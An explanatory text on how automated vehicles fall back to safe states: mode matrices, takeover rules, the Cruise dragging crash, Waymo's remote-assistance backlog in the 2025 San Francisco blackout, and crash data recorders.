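Engineers write these decisions down as a set of modes. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from a British vehicle-engineering company, builds each mode from the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, the manoeuvres it can perform and the equipment that must be working. When a fault or bad weather rules out the current mode, the vehicle changes to one it still qualifies for. It may drive more slowly, stop overtaking or avoid part of the route. HORIBA MIRA recommends listing the permitted combinations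 in a matrix. An invented one for a motorway car could look like this:

| Trigger | What the car still does | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors see less than 150 m | Everything, at a speed that suits the range | After 30 seconds of better visibility |
| A side radar fails | Keeps its lane but does not overtake | After a self-test while parked |
| The main computer fails | Drives to the next exit on the backup computer | After a workshop inspection |
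| All forward sensors fail | Brakes in its lane with hazard lights on | After a technician has recovered it |

How quickly the car must change mode depends on how soon the fault could cause harm. If the steering motor fails while the car is half a metre from the lane marking and drifting towards it at 1 m/s, the car crosses the marking in half a second. If a side radar fails, the car can delay the mode change until it next needs to change lanes.

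Restoring full function needs as much thought as reducing it. If fog makes the sensor range vary between 58 and 62 m, a car with a single threshold at 60 m will keep speeding up and slowing down. Separate thresholds for slowing down and speeding up prevent this, as they did for the pendulum that switched between a network and its backup. Faults are harder to handle because they can disappear without being fixed. A loose connector, for example, may work again as soon as the car stops shaking. Designers therefore often keep a restriction in place until someone has inspected the part, even if the fault seems to have gone.

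HORIBA MIRA also requires developers to treat every foreseeable situation that needs an immediate response as part of the operational design domain. If fog can form during a journey, a developer therefore can't exclude it from the domain. The car needs a mode that includes fog, even if all it does in that mode is slow down and leave the road.

### How far fog should slow a car

The rule that a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear also determines how much it should slow down in fog. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed v for a detection range d satisfies

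0.5v + v²/10 = d, so v = (−5 + √(25 + 40d)) / 2.

A range of 150 m allows a speed of 36 m/s (131 km/h). If fog cuts the range to 60 m, the limit falls to 22 m/s (80 km/h), and at 30 m it is 15 m/s (54 km/h). On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit for a 60 m range drops further, to 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

The formula gives the speed the car should have once it is in the fog, but slowing to that speed takes time. Suppose the car enters a fog bank at 36 m/s and slows at a comfortable 2 m/s². It needs about seven seconds and 200 m to reach 22 m/s, and until then it cannot stop within the range of its sensors. If a stationary lorry appears 60 m ahead just as the car enters the fog, the car will hit it at about 30 m/s even under full braking. A designer can make the car brake harder at the edge of the fog, which increases the risk of being hit from behind, or make it slow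 down earlier in response to weather reports or a gradual fall in sensor range.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to a state in which it can do no harm, usually by switching something off. An example is a guard that cuts the power to a rotating blade when someone lifts the cover. A moving car cannot immediately reach such a state. If a driverless car's steering and brakes switch off at 130 km/h, nobody can take over, so these functions must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working for at least a stated time after a fault.

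Designers usually achieve this with two channels that each have their own power supply, computer and connections to the brakes and steering. The backup can be much simpler than the main channel if it only has to stop the car in its lane.

The length of time the backup must run has a large effect on the safety calculation. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup once in 100,000 hours, and the two fail independently. If the backup needs 30 seconds to stop the car, the probability that it fails during the stop is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, and the car loses both channels this way at a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. If the car instead drives half an hour to its depot on the backup alone, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

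Both numbers are valid only if the backup was working when the main channel failed. If the car tests the backup only at the start of a ten-hour day, an average of five hours will have passed since the last test when the main channel fails. The chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten times as much as the drive to the depot. Frequent self-tests may therefore reduce the risk more than a better backup would. They do not protect against failures with a shared cause, such as a software mistake in both channels.

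### Asking a driver to take over

Some automated cars use a person as the backup. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility (unrelated to the FAME monitoring software), describes this person as qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to requests from the car and to obvious failures. SAE, the engineering society that defines the widely used levels of driving automation, calls such a system Level 3. At Levels 4 and 5, the system cannot rely on anyone to take over. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a car driving itself in a motorway traffic jam when emergency workers start directing traffic to an exit after a crash. The car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she drives it off the motorway.

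*Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the first part of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, calls such a request a transition demand, and the time the person has to assume control the transition period. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, puts numbers on the process:

1. The car checks continuously that the driver is available. The driver has to be in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two signs of activity, such as blinking or moving the controls, must have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a transition demand.
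2. The car issues a transition demand when it is about to reach a limit of the system or detects a fault. Within four seconds it must escalate the demand, for example by vibrating the seat.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin an automatic stop, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin at once if there is a severe fault.
4. The car slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on, until it stands still.

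The first version applied up to 60 km/h and had the car stop in its lane. Later amendments allow speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes during the stop. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². If the car is approaching a limit known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it therefore has to issue the transition demand at least 524 m before that point. If a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, a transition demand would come too late, and the system has to respond by itself.

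### Takeover experiments

Ten seconds may not be enough for every driver to resume control. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people use automated driving at 70 mph in a simulator and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and people who had been reading took longer on average. A rule based on the average driver would therefore begin the automatic stop before some drivers had resumed control. This is acceptable if the automatic stop is safe, but much less so if the designers were relying on the driver to avoid it.

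In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over from automation faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. The practice effect is a reason to distrust short takeover times from the laboratory, because a driver on the road may go months without a takeover request.

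Drivers who take over quickly can also drive poorly. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared drivers who had five seconds before reaching an obstacle with drivers who had seven. Those with less time acted sooner but generally drove worse. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. For much of that time, a car's computer could have recorded the takeover as complete while the driver was still steering poorly.

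A driver's gaze is weak evidence of readiness to take over, because someone can look straight at an obstacle and still expect the car to deal with it. In a test-track study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a car that steered and braked very reliably until it failed to respond to an object in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and the car had reminded inattentive drivers to supervise. These drivers received no transition demand, so the result does not measure how well such demands work.

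### The UN rules of 2026

Whether to rely on gaze is a current question in the new UN rules. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules completed Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving systems (ADS) whether or not a person may have to take over. Regulation 185 was still a draft at that point. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July.

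Under these rules, a vehicle that cannot continue must fall back to a mitigated risk condition. The rules set out when it must do so, but not how it gets there or what final form the condition takes, according to proposed guidance in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond a motorway exit or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the vehicle can still do.

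Older texts call a mitigated risk condition a "minimal risk condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that in SAE's levels the older term essentially covers where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. "Minimal" can overstate how safe this is, because a car stopped in the fast lane is rarely in the safest possible position. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than if the car had kept driving. The drafters were still replacing the old terms in May 2026, when they changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new phrase specifies the resulting condition but not the manoeuvre used to reach it.

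The rules distinguish between automated driving system (ADS) features with a fallback user and those without one. In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE objected to draft guidance that would have allowed different standards for stopping because a fallback user was present. In SAE's reading, a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain, with or without a fallback user, must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules while stopping.

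GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments on the handover that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026. If the user is not suitably engaged when the transition time runs out, the ADS would have to end a handover that it had started itself and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. If there is too little time for a handover, the ADS would have to skip it. During a handover, it would release control gradually, and could take more control again if the car began to move unsafely. Films or games that the car offers during automated driving would stop when the handover begins.

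The same group wanted a stricter test of whether the user is ready. The user would have to look at the relevant areas, be in a position to operate the controls, and respond appropriately to the handover. This at least partly addresses the weakness that Victor and colleagues found. A driver who only looks ahead would fail the test, though one who steers correctly for two seconds could still have overlooked something.

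In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK treated more basic questions as unsettled: how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess the risk in it, and what a manufacturer has to do afterwards.

### The EU's rules for vehicles without a driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. A vehicle that people can also drive may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is standing still, so there is no transition period in which a driver is asked to take over at speed. This removes the uncertainty about drivers' reactions, but the automatic fallback must work without a driver's help.

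The regulation recognises responses short of stopping, such as a temporary speed limit. A minimal risk manoeuvre ends with the vehicle in a "stable and stopped state" that "reduces the risk of a crash". Despite the word "minimal", the definition requires only that the risk be reduced. An operator on board or at a distance may request the manoeuvre. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever functions remain. The ADS still does the driving. At 6 km/h, the vehicle takes 18 seconds to cross a junction 30 m wide.

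So if a sensor fails, a lane-keeping car under Regulation 157 normally gives its driver ten seconds before it begins to stop, while a driverless shuttle under the EU rules can begin to stop immediately.

### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping removes the danger of hitting something ahead, but it does little to prevent the vehicle from being hit from behind and may make that more likely. Suppose a car stops in its lane in fog, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s sees it from 60 m away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she has 15 m left to brake. Braking at 7 m/s², she still hits the car at about 26 m/s, or 95 km/h. A car can also stop on a level crossing, in a tunnel that is filling with smoke, or across the exit of a fire station.

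The best place to stop depends on what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault could move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to halt at once. Reaching a better place requires more working equipment, so *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes hierarchies of end states from which a vehicle picks the best one it can still reach.

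Standards cover the simplest cases first. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and tests for two of them: the straight stop, in which the car brakes without following the lane, and the in-lane stop, in which it steers along the lane as it brakes. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* finds that current standards do not cover the variety of situations vehicles meet on real roads. It considers using the event that triggered the stop to help select the manoeuvre, which works only if the vehicle identifies the event correctly.

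### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but still hit her, and it stopped with her underneath.

The taxi then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) towards the kerb, at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries. According to the engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis accompanied an investigation Cruise had commissioned, the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact of this kind, the software was supposed to move the car out of traffic. If it had recognised a frontal collision, the car would have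 stayed where it was.

Exponent found that a side camera on the taxi captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials the next day, when many employees already knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the investigation, found that they had intended to disclose it by playing the full video. Internet problems disrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no deliberate plan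 to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards them.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

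The fallback worked as designed, but it acted on a wrong classification. The designers' mistake was to let a single uncertain classification set the car in motion after a collision with a person. More driving would not have exposed the problem soon. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, and the company estimated in its recall that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Reviewers of the design could have found the problem earlier by checking what the car would do after each possible wrong classification.

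Under the new UN rules, manufacturers would not necessarily have to report such a manoeuvre as a failed fallback. They must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. But SAE notes, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require such a report if the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with others on the way. The collision would still fall under the rules on monitoring after release.

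### Stopping too readily or continuing too long

Designers can compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving on. Suppose a car standing in a motorway lane gets hit on average once every 100 hours, and recovery takes 20 minutes. Each stop then carries a 1 in 300 chance of a collision. If the next exit is three minutes away, driving on is safer as long as the impaired car would crash less than once in 15 hours of driving. A car with one failed radar would probably meet that condition easily, but a car with no working forward sensors would not. These rates are invented, and real ones depend on the road, the traffic and the time of day. A full comparison would also weigh how severe each kind of crash is.

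The same calculation gives a different answer after a collision with a pedestrian. Suppose help takes five minutes to arrive, so that the chance of another collision if the car stays put is about 1 in 1,200. If moving would seriously injure anyone trapped under the car, and the two outcomes are equally bad, the car should stay unless the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,200. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time is not enough to justify moving. The car also needs separate evidence that the space underneath it is empty, or a person who can check.

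False alarms make it risky for a car to stop too readily. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day and makes one unnecessary stop per 1,000 hours, the fleet makes ten such stops a day. If each stop has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a collision, they cause about one collision a month. Designers can make the car wait for a second sign of trouble before it stops, as with a monitor's alarms, and have it slow down at the first sign so that it travels less far while it waits. During a two-second check, a car travels 72 m at 36 m/s but 44 m at 22 m/s.

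## Remote human help and fleet-wide failures

When a driverless car's software cannot determine whether to stop or drive on, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. Operators call this remote assistance. A few people serve the whole fleet, so this works only while few cars need help at once.

### What a remote assistant does

Seven operators described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. The vehicle's software normally starts the request for help. Waymo's assistants, for example, do not watch the cars continuously. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for a request.

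Motional describes a car that encounters unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area. The car stops, sends a remote assistant its view of the scene and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. If no plan works, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it. Motional's assistants can see through the outside cameras and sensors but not into the cabin. Zoox's assistants also receive the sounds the car picks up and its planned actions.

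At Waymo, software sends each car's request for help to an available assistant certified for that kind of task. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Assistants answer within seconds on average, and Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Of the seven operators, only Tesla described doing this on public roads. Its staff may take control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained assistants prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

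A remote driver needs more current video than a remote assistant does. At 10 mph, video that is 300 ms old shows the car 1.3 m behind its true position. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the operators' delays. Typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 ms, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 ms. Waymo's median was 150 ms from its US centres and 250 ms from the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. When the car is stationary, a delay of a quarter of a second matters little compared with the seconds a person needs to look and answer.

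The number of assistants matters more. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge whether that is enough, because all seven operators declined to disclose how often their assistants step in.

### When the assistant is wrong

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an error by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No", and the car drove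 past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

All seven operators had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the assurance. It is more plausible for advice that the car can check with its own sensors, such as a suggested path through a cyclist. The car has much less to check against when an assistant wrongly identifies a scene that the software has already failed to identify.

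It does have its own earlier estimate, though. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90 percent and assistants answer wrongly 1 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3 percent,

or one in twelve. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer might require a second person to confirm a "No" that contradicts the car's own estimate. The second opinion would add less if both people looked at the same unclear picture, and it would take up more staff time.

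Assistants can also prevent harm. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had started moving based only on a software classification.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the afternoon of Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions.

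Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation spiked and a backlog formed.

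Waymo's product director later told the city's supervisors that the cars coped well at first but overloaded the remote assistants as evening came, The Voice of San Francisco reports. A company spokesperson quoted by LightSource said the outage also disrupted local connectivity, which delayed some confirmations. Some cars stopped abruptly at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported.

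The fullest account is the city's filing to the state regulator, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which includes figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96 percent of these stops, which leaves about 64, close to the 62 retrievals by tow trucks and roadside crews that Waymo reported. The figure of 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some accounts is close to the number of stops, not the number of cars. Waymo cautions that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that a car needed the help it received.

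The city identified three cases in which the cars hindered its fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
- Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
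- At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers sent crews to a building fire and sent the operators an electronic message to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the units. A dispatcher who called the hotline was on hold at 5:53.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the cars still had to leave the streets, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie then phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, as he recounts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

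The hotline had already been weak during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a service can fail. Waymo has more than 800 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 800 cars sends a request once every two hours and that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The average number of busy assistants is

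800 × 30 s / 7,200 s = 3.3.

If every car instead sends a request every three minutes, the number rises to

800 × 30 s / 180 s = 133.

On an ordinary day, a few extra assistants greatly reduce the share of requests that have to wait. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as simple queueing models assume, about two-thirds would wait with four assistants on duty, but only 6 percent would wait with seven. An operator with ten assistants for these cars would see almost no delays for months and could easily conclude that it had plenty of staff.

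In a blackout, even a large team falls behind. Suppose 70 assistants worked only for these 800 cars. They could answer 140 requests a minute. If each car drives for two and a half minutes between requests, the fleet settles at 350 cars driving, 70 receiving help and 380 stopped in a queue, where they wait an average of 2.7 minutes. In practice the wait would probably be longer, because Waymo's assistants also serve other cities and stopped cars cause traffic jams that the cars behind them have trouble handling.

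### Why a safe stop can block an ambulance

For a single car, waiting at a dark junction is a reasonable fallback because the car hits nobody and other drivers can usually get past. A hazard analysis of that car could correctly rate the risk as low.

When hundreds of cars run the same software, they become uncertain at the same kind of junction, and they depend on the same maps, mobile network and remote assistants. The blackout multiplied their requests for help and weakened the network that carried them. It also caused more emergencies, such as people trapped in lifts. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507.

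Suppose an ambulance can take any of three parallel streets, and on a normal day each has a one in 1,000 chance of being blocked by a stalled car. If the blockages are independent, all three streets are blocked one time in a billion. If a blackout raises the probability for each street to 20 percent, all three are blocked one time in 125. A common cause defeats redundant valves or similar neural networks in the same way.

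Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In his view, programming cars to stop and seek help when uncertain is common practice, but Waymo could not handle so many doing so at once. The software also contributed, because its designers had chosen when cars should request confirmation for a much smaller fleet.

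### The Fourth of July 2026

San Francisco had trouble again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning and a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to manage where they went. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion and that some vehicles apparently ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through either, so removing some vehicles took three to four hours.

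More remote assistants would not have solved this, because an assistant cannot recharge a battery or suggest a path when a car has nowhere to go. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, so an operator could have kept its cars away or sent them in with more charge.

Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the same stalled vehicles could have blocked emergency crews. He asked the state to require operators to keep disabled vehicles out of traffic lanes, adapt routes and service during emergencies, share live data with cities, and show through testing that their cars can handle large events.

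### Remedies

Letting cars make more decisions without help directly reduces the load on assistants. In the staffing example, removing nine out of ten requests would cut the number of busy assistants from 133 to 13. Waymo has updated its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the crossings were independent, zero incidents in 7,000 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 2,300. At that rate, 800 cars that each cross a dark junction every three minutes would have about seven incidents an hour. Assistants may also have approved some of the 7,000 crossings, so they may not all test how well the cars decide without help.

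Waymo also told a hearing of the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo gave no figures for the extra staff. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency, which would help staff answer an ambulance crew before handling a car's routine request.

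Zoox described another option in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available when the assistants are stretched. This can prevent a queue if the operator acts early. Closing the service to new passengers does not clear cars that have already stalled, as was seen in San Francisco after 5:55 p.m.

Emergency crews also need a way to reach the operator that still works when other systems fail. California's AB 1777 requires operators to staff a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco also wanted its messages about areas to avoid to go directly into Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away without a phone call. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

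The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants the location and duration of every long stop, because an exercise based on real stops can reveal, for example, that cars tend to block the street outside a fire station. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the regulator. The case for secrecy seems weak for stops on public streets, where anyone can see them, although competitors would learn more from a complete record than from scattered sightings.

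Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules for remote operations to require backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. The Cyprus Mail reports that both say operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in December 2025 that it was drafting standards for remote drivers, and Markey's office has announced a bill on where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what operators must report.

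A limit based on the size of each company's fleet would still miss part of the risk. Two operators with 400 cars each would both be below a threshold of 500, but they could rely on the same mobile network and stall on the same streets in the same power cut.

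## Audit trails and the protection of recorded data

After the San Francisco blackout, the city could describe how Waymo's cars had behaved because the cars had recorded their stops and Waymo had disclosed the totals. The city has requested the details of each stop, which would let it check those totals. To rely on an audit trail, outsiders also need a way to confirm that nobody has altered it.

### What an investigator has to establish

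Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist at dusk on an empty street. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for such recorders, points out that the automated driving system (ADS) may be the only witness. Investigators have five questions, and each one determines something the car has to log:

| Question | What the car has to log |
|---|---|
| Who or what was in control? | Each change of control and its cause, takeover requests, use of the pedals and wheel, answers from remote assistants |
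| What did the car sense? | Camera, lidar and radar data with the time of capture, and sensor faults |
| What did the software infer? | Detected objects with their positions, labels and confidence, and any monitor alarms |
| What did it command? | The planned path, the steering and braking commands, and how the car responded |
| Which version ran? | Identifiers for the software, the network's weights, the map and the sensor calibration |

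*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), written for the UK's transport ministry, explains that in Great Britain, if the record shows the ADS was in control, the company behind it is liable and the person on board is not. The record needs to show the system's status before impact as well as at impact. In 2022, NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes of Teslas into stationary emergency and roadworks vehicles and found that, on average, the Autopilot driver-assistance system had given up control less than a second before impact. A log of only the status at impact would not have shown that Autopilot had been steering until then.

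Logging both inferences and commands narrows the search for the cause. If the network detected the cyclist and the planner commanded full braking, but the car did not slow down, investigators should examine the brakes. If no cyclist appears among the detected objects, they should start with the camera and the network.

The software version matters because manufacturers update cars remotely, and a car may receive new software the night after a crash. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's entire contents, identifies the exact weights more reliably than a version number, which someone could reuse.

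### Recorders in cars, aircraft, trains and ships

Most new cars already carry a crash recorder, or event data recorder (EDR). UN Regulation No. 160 describes how it keeps overwriting a temporary memory with the latest values, such as speed and braking. In a crash, the recorder permanently saves the last few seconds of data.

According to Chen and Hynd, crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. One trigger in Regulation 160 is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 ms, but an 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h and carries her along slows by only 1.6 km/h. The regulation also excludes the car's identity, its location, and the date and time from the record, which protects the driver's privacy but makes the data harder to match with other logs.

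Other vehicles record for much longer:

| Recorder | Main contents | Period kept |
|---|---|---|
| Car crash recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Seconds around a crash |
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Flight controls, engines, attitude, autopilot modes | Last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Voices and other sounds | Last 2 hours on many airliners, 25 on newer ones |
| US locomotive recorder | Speed, throttle, brakes | Last 48 hours |
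| Ship's voyage data recorder | Position, radar picture, bridge audio, rudder and engine orders | 48 hours in protected capsules, 30 days inside the ship |

Even a two-hour recording can be too short to preserve evidence of an accident. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept running on the ground and overwrote the audio of the accident. A US law passed later that year raised the required recording time to 25 hours.

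These recorders suit machines with a crew and conventional controls. A flight data recorder can show that the autopilot commanded a descent. If a neural network had found the runway in a camera image, investigators would also need the image.

### The DSSAD in the 2026 UN rules

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps two kinds of record of what an automated driving system (ADS) does. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules, which governments can still block, require every vehicle with an ADS to have a DSSAD whose data is available for oversight.

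One kind of record is a list of events with their times. The events in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* include switching an ADS feature on or off, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and starting a fallback. Chen and Hynd add takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe faults. Each entry takes little space, so the car can log events throughout its working life.

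The other is a detailed recording around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle motion and sensor data. The rules require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts of early 2026 still did not specify whether images were compulsory, and the drafting group did not propose making them mandatory until April. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the text in June with further changes to the recording requirements.

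Fourteen seconds of data would have covered the critical part of the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The 7 seconds recorded after a crash would show a car moving off again, as the Cruise taxi did, only if it moved within that time.

A recorder also has to keep working after a crash, which may cut its power or set the battery on fire. In February 2026 the group that drafts the rules for both crash recorders and DSSADs agreed on wording for power and communication failures. It had not decided whether storage should resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

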